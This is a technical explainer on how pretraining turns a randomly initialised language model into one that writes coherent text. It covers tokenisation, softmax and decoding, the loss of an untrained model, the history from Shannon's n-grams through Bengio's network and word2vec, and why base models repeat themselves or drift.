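# How pretraining makes language models coherent, and what is still not understood about the meaning they learn

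## How a language model produces text and what training changes

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, long chains of multiplication and addition whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network produces a jumble of word fragments. Pretraining runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next piece better. Afterwards the network writes fluent prose, and the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent related words and ideas inside it lie close together or along consistent directions. The procedure is simple and can be written down exactly, but it is much less settled why it arranges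 these vectors by meaning and how much of that arrangement researchers can read.

A modern language model that has only been pretrained writes mostly grammatical sentences, but its text can repeat itself, drift, or lack a fixed task or speaker. The word salad that people often expect from such a model usually comes from a network that hasn't been trained at all.

### From text to a hidden state

A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, describe how the most common method builds its vocabulary of tokens. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released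 in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard model to study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are often split into more. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

For each token, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version, each embedding has 768 numbers, and this length is the model's width. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the embedding can't reflect what the token means in a particular sentence. The lecture slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* give the example "The chicken didn't cross the street because it was too tired", where a fixed vector for "it" can't encode that "it" refers to the chicken.

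The network's layers add the context that the fixed vector lacks. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each updates the vector at every position in two steps. First, attention computes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors, and adds it to the position's vector. Then an MLP, a block of simple units or "neurons", processes each position's vector separately and adds the result to that vector. A position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the hidden state at "it" can draw on "chicken" and "street" but not on "tired". The model can combine all three only at "tired" or later.

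### From a hidden state to the next token

To predict what follows, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position, *h*, and multiplies it by one more matrix, the readout. The readout has one row per token. The dot product of row *W_v* with *h* gives token *v* its logit, *z_v*, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

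p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

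Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all". It gives the same text every time for the same context, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "your" comes up about 15 times in 100. Each token in the tail of the distribution is unlikely, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, and together they are sampled often enough to spoil sentences. A common remedy is to divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is almost greedy. At 100, the four words each have a probability of 0.25.

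The model adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs the whole calculation again. Once "all" is added, "the" becomes the most likely next word. Generating a page of text takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

### What training adjusts

Pretraining measures how bad a model's predictions are with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. For example, if the actual next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the loss is 0.81; if it is "that", the loss is 2.51. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, and guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of ln(50,257), or 10.82. During training, the model always gets the real preceding text, even where its most probable prediction was wrong. When it generates text, it continues from its own output,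 including any mistakes.

An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights at once, in the readout, the layers and the embeddings, a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A network that gives "flowers" a high probability after a list of roses, dahlias and peonies has a lower loss than one that does not. Training changes the weights only to lower the loss, and nobody tells the network what a noun is or that roses are flowers.

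A model starts with random weights, a step called random initialisation. Pretraining turns this network into a base model, and developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to Jurafsky and Martin, post-training now has three parts: instruction tuning on examples of requests and responses, preference alignment on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Most people have only used models that went through all these stages, which may be why they underrate base models.

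Fluent text is grammatical and reads naturally from one phrase to the next, while coherent text keeps to a subject as a whole, with sentences that are consistent with each other and develop toward a point or outcome. "The council approved the budget on Tuesday. Her lamp had always been the warmer of the two, so the river turned north" is fluent but incoherent. "Council approve budget Tuesday. Mayor sign it after. Now workers fix road" is coherent but not fluent. The loss measures neither quality directly. It falls when the model predicts the next token better, and learning grammatical endings and consistent plots can both help with that, though not equally often.

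### Why an untrained model writes nonsense

The sizes of GPT-2 small are enough to work out what a random network does. Suppose that the readout is separate from the input embeddings and that its weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, the value in OpenAI's code. Each logit is then a sum of 768 products, a random weight times an entry of the hidden state. A normalisation step just before the readout fixes the squared length of the hidden state at 768. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, give the variance of such a logit as the weight variance times the width:

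s² = 0.02² × 768 ≈ 0.307

The standard deviation *s* is about 0.55, so a typical token's score is about half a point above or below the average. That is a very small difference in a softmax.

The expected loss follows. The logit of the true token averages zero, because the random weights have no connection with the text. The average of exp(z) over normally distributed logits is exp(s²/2), slightly more than one, so the denominator of the softmax is about 50,257 × exp(s²/2). Taking the logarithm gives

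expected loss ≈ ln(50,257) + s²/2 ≈ 10.82 + 0.15 = 10.98

An untrained network does a little worse than uniform guessing because it arbitrarily gives some tokens higher probabilities than others. The differences are small in absolute terms. The largest of 50,257 normally distributed logits is typically a little over four standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.35 here. The most likely token therefore gets roughly nine times the uniform probability, which is still less than 0.02 per cent.

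Measurements agree closely with the prediction. In *Supplementary code for the Build a Large Language Model From Scratch book*, Raschka builds an untrained model with GPT-2 small's width and vocabulary and runs it over a short story. The loss is 10.988 on one part of the story and 10.981 on the rest. (The readout has a standard deviation of 0.021, the software's default, which barely changes the prediction.) When the model continues "Every effort moves you" by greedy decoding, it produces "rentingetic wasnم refres RexMeCHicular stren". Greedy decoding doesn't help because chance determines which token ranks highest. Sampling is no better, since each draw is nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and any particular ten-token continuation has a probability of around one in 10⁴⁷.

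*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) provides a second check by measuring entropy at the first saved checkpoint of a small model called OPT-125M. Entropy is the spread of a probability distribution, and it is greatest when all tokens are equally likely. Across contexts with 71 different verbs, the average entropy was 8.857 out of a possible 9.011, or 98.3 per cent. The shortfall of 0.154 equals the value of s²/2 found above, and OPT-125M has the same width as GPT-2 small. Its vocabulary is much smaller, at 8,192 tokens, but s² does not depend on vocabulary size.

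An untrained network's output depends on its context, because a different context gives a different hidden state and so different logits. But this dependence is unrelated to what follows the context in real text. The rows of the readout point in random directions, so nothing makes the row for "fish" line up with the hidden states that occur before "fish". The calculation leaves out two effects. The released GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and readout, so its logits are not independent of the tokens it has just processed. Random networks also have some systematic token preferences, but neither effect makes the output more like English.

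The nonsense contains recognisable pieces, such as "Was" and "Rex" in Raschka's sample, because the tokeniser's vocabulary already included frequent strings before the network existed. With uniform guessing, a word that is a single token has a probability of 1 in 50,257, while a word that takes two tokens has that probability squared. Lesci and colleagues prove a more general version of this and find that the advantage persists after training but is much smaller. In models with 850 million parameters, a string of characters gets about 2.7 times the probability if the vocabulary contains it whole.

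How close a model's first predictions are to uniform depends on its design. If the initial readout weights have a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, the variance of the logits grows with width, and at a width of 1,600 the loss would start 0.32 above that of uniform guessing. Many newer recipes use smaller initial readout weights in wider networks. Schaeffer and Koyejo give an example in which the loss of a model of width 4,096 starts only 0.003 above that of uniform guessing. Some developers set the readout weights to zero, which makes the first predictions exactly uniform.

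### One step of training

The four-word example shows how a gradient step begins to build the missing tie. Suppose the text really continues "So long and thanks for the". The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the true token. A step of size one subtracts this gradient from the logits.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Change in logit | Logit after | Probability after |
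|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| the (true) | 0.9 | 0.33 | +0.67 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.58 | 0.07 |

The loss falls from 1.11 to 0.56. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) points out that raising one probability lowers the rest for free, since they must add up to 1. The gradient goes further and pushes each rival's logit down as well, hardest where the model had put the most probability. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) makes the contest explicit by rewriting the loss for a true token *x*:

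loss = log(1 + Σ exp(h·W_v − h·W_x)), summed over every other token v

Everything in this formula is a comparison between the true token's row and some other row, as measured against the current hidden state.

Real training changes the weights, which in turn changes the logits. In the readout, the row for the true token shifts towards *h*, and every other row shifts away from *h* in proportion to its token's probability. At GPT-2's scale, an untrained model gives the true token a probability of about 0.002 per cent. A step that raises its logit by one point increases this to about 0.005 per cent and lowers each of the other 50,256 logits by an average of 0.00002. If the other logits are all equal, the true token's logit must be about 10.8 points higher to give it a probability of one half, so training takes a great many steps.

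Training a model repeatedly on a small amount of text can teach it to memorize that text. Raschka's exercise then trains the model on that same short story, about 5,000 tokens long, in repeated passes. According to the publisher's summary of the chapter (Manning, *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*), the loss on the training portion kept falling, while the loss on the held-out portion stalled after the second pass. By the end, the model wrote coherent text but often copied passages word for word.

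A training step helps on new text only if it changes predictions in contexts other than the one it was computed from. If a step adds some multiple of *h*, the hidden state in the training context, to a token's row of the readout matrix, then in another context with hidden state *h′* the token's logit changes by the same multiple of the dot product *h·h′*. The logit therefore moves the same way in both contexts when the two hidden states point in similar directions, and stays the same in the second context when they are at right angles. How training on one sentence affects predictions in another thus depends on how the model's hidden states are arranged, which training also changes.

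## From counted word sequences to word vectors, 1948 to 2016

Researchers generated text from statistics long before they used neural networks. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, produced samples of imitation English using only the frequencies of letters and words. He was working out how much capacity a communication line needs, and he treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to that problem.

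### Shannon's approximations to English

Shannon started with letters drawn at random and added more of the statistics of English at each stage.

| Statistics used | Start of the sample |
|---|---|
| None: 26 letters and a space, all equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Frequencies of single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| Frequencies of letter triples | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
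| Frequencies of single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Frequencies of word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

The top row resembles the output of an untrained language model, for much the same reason.

For the letter-pair sample, Shannon opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He turned to another page, read until he found that letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. He then searched for that new letter in the same way. This method picks each letter with the probability that it follows the previous one in English. A language model samples in the same way, but with a much longer context. Shannon stopped at word pairs because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

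Shannon's samples read well over stretches about twice as long as the sequences whose statistics he used to generate them. The sample based on word pairs contains "attack on an English writer that the character of this", ten words that could come from a real sentence, even though each word was chosen using only the one before it. The sample as a whole has no topic.

Shannon also estimated the redundancy of English, the share of a text that the structure of the language determines. He put it at roughly 50 per cent, counting only structure spanning up to about eight letters. In his follow-up paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he estimated it at roughly 75 per cent, and perhaps more if structure spanning paragraphs and chapters is included. Much of what makes text predictable therefore depends on longer stretches of text.

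### Why counting runs out

A run of *n* words is an n-gram. An n-gram model does what Shannon did, with stored counts in place of the book. A trigram model, for example, estimates the probability of the word *w* after the words *u* and *v* as

P(w | u, v) = count(u v w) / count(u v)

Longer runs would capture more of the context, but the number of possible runs soon exceeds the number of words in any collection of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-word runs. A corpus of a trillion words contains at most a trillion of them, one for every 300 billion possibilities. Most of the missing runs are gibberish, but many are ordinary phrases that just don't appear in that corpus. Pure counting gives each of these a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the loss infinite.

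The usual repair is to mix in the counts of shorter runs:

P(w | u, v) = α₀/V + α₁·p(w) + α₂·p(w | v) + α₃·p(w | u, v)

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary and the α's are weights that add up to 1. The trigram count gets most of the weight after a common pair of words, and the shorter counts get most of it after a rare pair. This removes the zeros. But Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that such a model in effect joins together short pieces of text that appeared in its training data. It uses only a word or two of context for most predictions, and it doesn't take into account that some words are alike.

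### Similar words, similar vectors

Bengio and colleagues illustrated the second problem with two sentences: "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room". A person who has read one finds the other unsurprising, but the two share only the word "in", so n-gram counts from the first barely help predict the second. Some earlier models had sorted words into classes and counted sequences of classes. Bengio and colleagues instead gave each word a vector of 30 to 100 numbers, which the model learned during training.

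Their network looks up the vectors of the preceding words, joins them end to end into one long vector *x*, and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U·tanh(d + Hx)

The letters *b*, *d*, *W*, *U* and *H* stand for trainable weights, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. (Some versions omit the direct term *Wx*.) A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Cat" and "dog" tend to come before the same sorts of words, so gradient steps change their vectors in similar ways. Because the network is a smooth function, nearby vectors give similar predictions. Training on a sentence about a cat therefore also raises the probability of the matching sentence about a dog, and of many other variants.

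The vectors also keep the model small. The network trained on Associated Press news used five words of context and a vocabulary of 17,964, and had about 12 million weights. A table of every possible six-word sequence would need about 3 × 10²⁵ entries. Each extra word of context would multiply the size of the table by 17,964, but it adds only a fixed number of weights to the network.

Bengio and colleagues measured the results in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312. A network averaged with a trigram model reached 252, which lowered the loss from 5.74 to 5.53, and the best network on its own reached 268. Extending the context from two words to four lowered one network's perplexity from 293 to 279, but the corresponding n-gram model's only from 323 to 321. The advantage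 was smaller on the larger news corpus, 109 against 117, and training on it took three weeks on 40 processors for five passes over 14 million words.

### The distributional hypothesis and pointwise mutual information

Linguists had proposed decades earlier that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

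One can apply the distributional hypothesis without a neural network by building a large table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Each cell holds a number for how strongly the two words go together, and words with similar rows should have similar meanings. Raw counts are a poor choice for the cells because "the" occurs near almost every word, and its high counts obscure the more informative ones.

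Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w, c) / (P(w)·P(c)) ]

Suppose that "coffee" has a probability of 0.01, "cup" has a probability of 0.02, and the two occur together with a probability of 0.001. If they were independent, that last probability would be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The true figure is five times as high, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 5, or 1.61. Pairs that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts have a PMI of zero, and pairs that do so less often have a negative PMI. For a pair that never occurs together, the formula gives minus infinity, which is awkward because most pairs in a real table never occur together.

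### word2vec

Ten years after Bengio's network, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google published a much faster way to train word vectors in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). They observed that most of the computation came from the hidden layer, the tanh part of the formula above, and removed it. Because they wanted good vectors rather than a good language model, they could use words on both sides of a position. They tried two designs, which became the software package word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle. Skip-gram takes the middle word and predicts each of its neighbours.

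Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, **w** for when it is the middle word and **c** for when it is a neighbour. The dot product **w·c** is the logit, and a softmax turns it into a probability.

The softmax is expensive, because its denominator has a term for every word in a vocabulary that may run to millions. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours in the text, the program also draws *k* random words as false neighbours, and the model learns to tell real from false. It computes the probability that a pair is real as σ(**w·c**), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and training maximises

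log σ(**w·c**) + the sum over the *k* false neighbours **c′** of log σ(−**w·c′**)

Values of *k* between 2 and 5 were enough for large corpora. A single machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day. Better hardware explains some of the speedup over Bengio's model, which took three weeks to train, but the simpler model also made a large difference.

### What word2vec computes

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that the dot products approach PMI, up to a constant, even though this procedure never explicitly computes PMI.

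The proof starts by collecting every term of the training objective that involves one particular pair. Write #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs that contain each word in its role, and *N* for the total number of pairs. The pair appears #(w, c) times as a real example. It also appears as a false one. The word *w* comes up #(w) times, each time with *k* random draws, and a draw lands on *c* with probability #(c)/N. With *x* for the dot product **w·c**, the pair's share of the objective is

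#(w, c)·log σ(x) + k·#(w)·#(c)/N · log σ(−x)

Next comes an assumption: the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to take any value without disturbing the others. Each pair then has its own separate maximum, where the derivative with respect to *x* is zero:

#(w, c)·σ(−x) = k·#(w)·#(c)/N · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals eˣ, this rearranges to

eˣ = #(w, c)·N / (#(w)·#(c)) × 1/k

The first factor on the right is the ratio inside the PMI, written in counts. Taking logarithms gives the result:

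**w·c** = PMI(w, c) − ln k

The coffee example shows why. In a million pairs, "coffee" and "cup" occur together 1,000 times as a real pair. If *k* is 1, they also occur about 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 times as a false pair. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 1,000 out of 1,200, or 0.83, and σ(x) equals 0.83 when *x* is 1.61. If *k* is 5, they occur about 1,000 times as a false pair, so the best estimate is one half and the dot product is ln 5 − ln 5, or zero.

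Arranged in a grid, all these dot products form the PMI table with ln *k* subtracted from every cell. The model learns two much smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose product approximates the full table, without ever building that table. Mathematicians call this factorising a matrix. Levy and Goldberg's English Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table has 36 billion cells, whereas two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors hold about 380 million numbers.

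The result connects the distributional hypothesis to the geometry of word vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context word, their vectors must have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors also point in enough different directions, the two word vectors must be identical. Words that appear in nearly the same contexts should therefore get nearly the same vectors, although Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training brings similar words together.

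The assumption that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table does not hold at practical sizes. With one false neighbour per real one, the trained model missed the best possible value of the objective by 31 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7 per cent at 1,000. When the vectors can't reproduce the table, errors on rare pairs affect the objective less than errors on frequent ones, because frequent pairs contribute more terms.

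That weighting may help word2vec with grammar. Levy and Goldberg also tested the shifted PMI table without any training, setting every negative cell to zero. The table came within 0.0001 per cent of the best possible value of word2vec's training objective. It matched people's ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did, with a correlation of 0.687 against 0.666. On analogies between grammatical forms, it answered 47 per cent correctly, against 63 per cent for word2vec. Compressing the table with a standard method that weights all cells equally gave 45 per cent at best, so compression alone doesn't explain word2vec's lead. Levy and Goldberg suspected that grammatical questions depend on common words such as "the" and "will", whose cells word2vec fits most closely.

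Methods that count words and methods that predict them can therefore draw on the same statistics. This was not obvious in 2003, when Bengio and colleagues tried feeding their network fixed vectors made from co-occurrence frequencies and did not get good results. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the factorisation argument to models that predict the next token.

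### King minus man plus woman

The best-known finding about word vectors is that they can be added and subtracted in meaningful ways. Mikolov and colleagues cite an earlier result by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, who found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" seems to be about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although no one had labelled any word as male, female or royal.

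To measure how general this was, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of the form "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?" About half concern meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and the rest grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. The program computes *a\** − *a* + *b* and answers with the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. With the best skip-gram vectors, it got 65.6 per cent right, with synonyms counted as errors. With one set of vectors, it wrongly matched uranium with plutonium when given copper and its symbol Cu.

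Theorists have since derived such parallel steps from co-occurrence statistics, but the test makes them look more regular than they are. The program isn't allowed to answer with any of the three words in the question, a detail that popular accounts often omit. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction. The nearest word was then the third word in the question in 93 per cent of cases and the second in another 5 per cent. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", those words are "king" and "woman".

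A little algebra shows how demanding the unrestricted test is. For vectors of length one, the right answer *b\** beats *b* only if

(a\* − a)·(b\* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

The left side is large when the two steps, or offsets, point the same way, and the right side is large when *b* and *b\** are far apart. If the offsets have equal length, the condition holds only when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes from this kind of breakdown that the offsets in the test are not similar enough to support the arithmetic.

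Even with the ban in place, a correct answer need not come from the offset. Linzen tried ignoring *a* and *a\** and answering with the nearest neighbour of *b*. This got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because the nearest word to a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45 per cent right. Consistent offsets should work equally well when the questions are reversed, but reversing them cut accuracy on matching American cities with states from 69 to 17 per cent. The offset does help, since over all categories in one set of vectors the standard method scored 60 per cent, while the nearest neighbour of *b* alone scored 24.

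The choice of questions also inflates the method's scores. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) noted that capitals and their countries make up 57 per cent of the original questions about meaning. They wrote a more balanced test with 40 relations and 99,200 questions. Vectors from GloVe, a method related to word2vec, scored 80.4 per cent on the old test and 28.5 per cent on the new one. The table gives the results by type for another set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues made by compressing a PMI table.

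| Type of relation | Example | Range over ten relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | follow : following | 20–71% | 45% |
| Word formation | usual : usually | 0–24% | 10% |
| Dictionary relations | sofa : couch | 0–33% | 11% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 0–77% | 20% |

Accuracy is far higher on analogies based on inflection than on those based on relations a dictionary lists, such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes. Accuracy on male and female pairs, the relation in the royal example, was 25 per cent. Some wrong answers were forms of a word in the question. For example, the answer for "cherry is to red as potato is to what" was "potatoes".

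A model with a low score may still encode the relation in some form other than a fixed offset. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) adapted the same 40 relations to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights. Multiplying a word's hidden state by one matrix per relation reproduced the model's own answer 90 per cent of the time for inflection and word formation, and 40 per cent for other relations. Adding a fixed vector instead failed to reproduce the model's answers for the grammatical relations.

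### What one vector per word cannot hold

Word2vec, like a language model's embedding table, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, the vectors don't reflect word order. Adding the vectors for the words in "dog bites man" gives the same total as adding those for "man bites dog".

Sums are still good at picking out a topic. For any context vector **c** and two word vectors **u** and **v**,

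exp(**c**·(**u** + **v**)) = exp(**c·u**) × exp(**c·v**)

so a context word gets a high score from the sum only if it suits both words. The vectors closest to "Vietnam" plus "capital" include "Hanoi", and those closest to "Russian" plus "river" include "Volga River", though "Moscow" comes first.

Idioms and names don't fit this pattern, because the meaning of "Air Canada" is not a combination of the meanings of "air" and "Canada". Mikolov and colleagues therefore looked for words that occur together unusually often and treated each such phrase as a single unit. They scored a candidate phrase by subtracting a small discount from the number of times its two words occur in a row, then dividing by the product of the words' separate counts. Apart from the discount and a constant, this is the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. The method can give "Air Canada" its own vector, but it needs enough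 examples of every phrase, so it has the same sparsity problem as n-grams.

A sentence-completion test gives some idea of how much is lost when a model ignores word order. The test has 1,040 sentences, each missing one word that must be chosen from five candidates. Mikolov and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39 per cent for a four-word n-gram model, 48 per cent for skip-gram and 55.4 per cent for recurrent networks, which read the words in sequence. A weighted combination of skip-gram and recurrent networks reached 58.9 per cent, so each captured some information that the other missed.

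Words with several senses pose a different problem. All occurrences of "bank" go into the same counts, whether the text is about money or rivers. Suppose one in ten occurrences refers to a riverside, and "river" is 50 times as common as usual around those and as common as usual around the rest. The pooled ratio is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, and the PMI of "bank" with "river" is 1.8. It would be 3.9 for the riverside sense alone and zero for the financial sense, so the single vector is fitted to a value that is right for neither. Gladkova and colleagues had to work around the same difficulty in their test by leaving words such as "walks", which can be a noun or a verb, out of the grammatical questions. Word2vec lacks the hidden states that could keep the senses apart.

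## Why text from a pretrained-only model goes wrong, 2015 to 2025

Recurrent networks, unlike word2vec, carry a hidden state forward as they process text. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy trained one on *War and Peace* to predict the next character, and sampled text from it every hundred training steps. At step 100 it produced strings like "tyntd-iafhatawiaoihrdemot", already separated by spaces. By step 300 it used quotation marks and full stops, and by step 500 it could spell short words such as "His" and "Which". At about step 2,000 most of the words were real and the names came from the novel, as in "Pierre aking his soul came to the packs". The progression resembles Shannon's table, but none of the samples makes sense for longer than a phrase.

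Four years later, pretraining alone produced far better text. In February 2019 OpenAI published a news article by GPT-2 about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, noted that OpenAI's best samples relied on randomness in decoding. They gave GPT-2 Large the same unicorn opening and generated continuations with two other decoding methods. One repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and the other produced incoherent text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Both used the same weights, so the weights alone can't explain why text from base models is incoherent. People who call these models incoherent may mean any of three separate faults: repetition, drift, and the lack of a fixed task or speaker.

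### Repetition and the choice of decoder

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages it had not trained on and had it continue them for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages this way to compare with human text. Besides greedy decoding, they tried beam search, which keeps the *b* most probable partial texts at each step and extends all of them. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Perplexity here measures how predictable each text is to GPT-2.

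| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, *b* = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that the model typically gave each token a probability of about 67 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for human text. Greedy decoding and beam search therefore find text to which the model gives a much higher probability than it gives to what people write, but that text is bad, so a better search wouldn't help.

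Even a perfect model would have this problem to some extent. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that something was wrong with the coin. Text with the most predictable word in every position is unusual in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people also avoid stating the obvious, which would make them use the most probable words less often.

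Sampling at temperature 1 has the opposite problem of producing text that is less predictable to GPT-2 than human text is, because some draws land in the tail of unlikely tokens. If the tail holds 5 per cent of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage will contain an average of ten tokens from it, and only one passage in nearly 30,000 will contain none.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, removes the tail of unlikely tokens. At each step the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the others, and rescales the kept probabilities to add up to 1. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the probabilities were 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If *p* = 0.9, the first three words stay, since they total 0.92. Their new probabilities are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and "that" can no longer occur. The set shrinks to a token or two where the next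 word is nearly certain and grows to hundreds where many words would fit. Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens, which is too many in the first case or too few in the second. On a score that combined human ratings with diversity, nucleus sampling got 0.97, top-k with 640 tokens got 0.94, and unrestricted sampling got 0.67, so nucleus sampling was only slightly better than top-k with a well-chosen number.

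Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a theoretical reason why truncation works. A readout that computes 50,000 logits from a hidden state of about a thousand numbers can't reproduce every possible distribution, so some probability ends up on tokens that could never come next. They proved that discarding all tokens below a certain probability can guarantee that every remaining token is possible, though some may still be poor choices.

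The size of the nucleus also depends on temperature, because most software applies temperature before selecting the nucleus. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one story by Llama-3.1-8B, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. Although the model was fully trained, its output at temperature 2 was word salad.

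### Why a repeated phrase repeats again

Truncation avoids most loops but doesn't explain why they happen. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-weight model on Wikipedia articles, where a sentence almost never repeats the one before it. They pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each of its tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens, and further copies kept raising it until it levelled off.

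The likely cause is that models learn to copy during pretraining. Names and set phrases recur in real documents, so a model lowers its loss by finding an earlier occurrence of the same words and copying what came next. It also copies whole sentences, though these rarely recur in real documents. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating sentences of random tokens also raised the probability of their tokens to nearly 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for such sentences.

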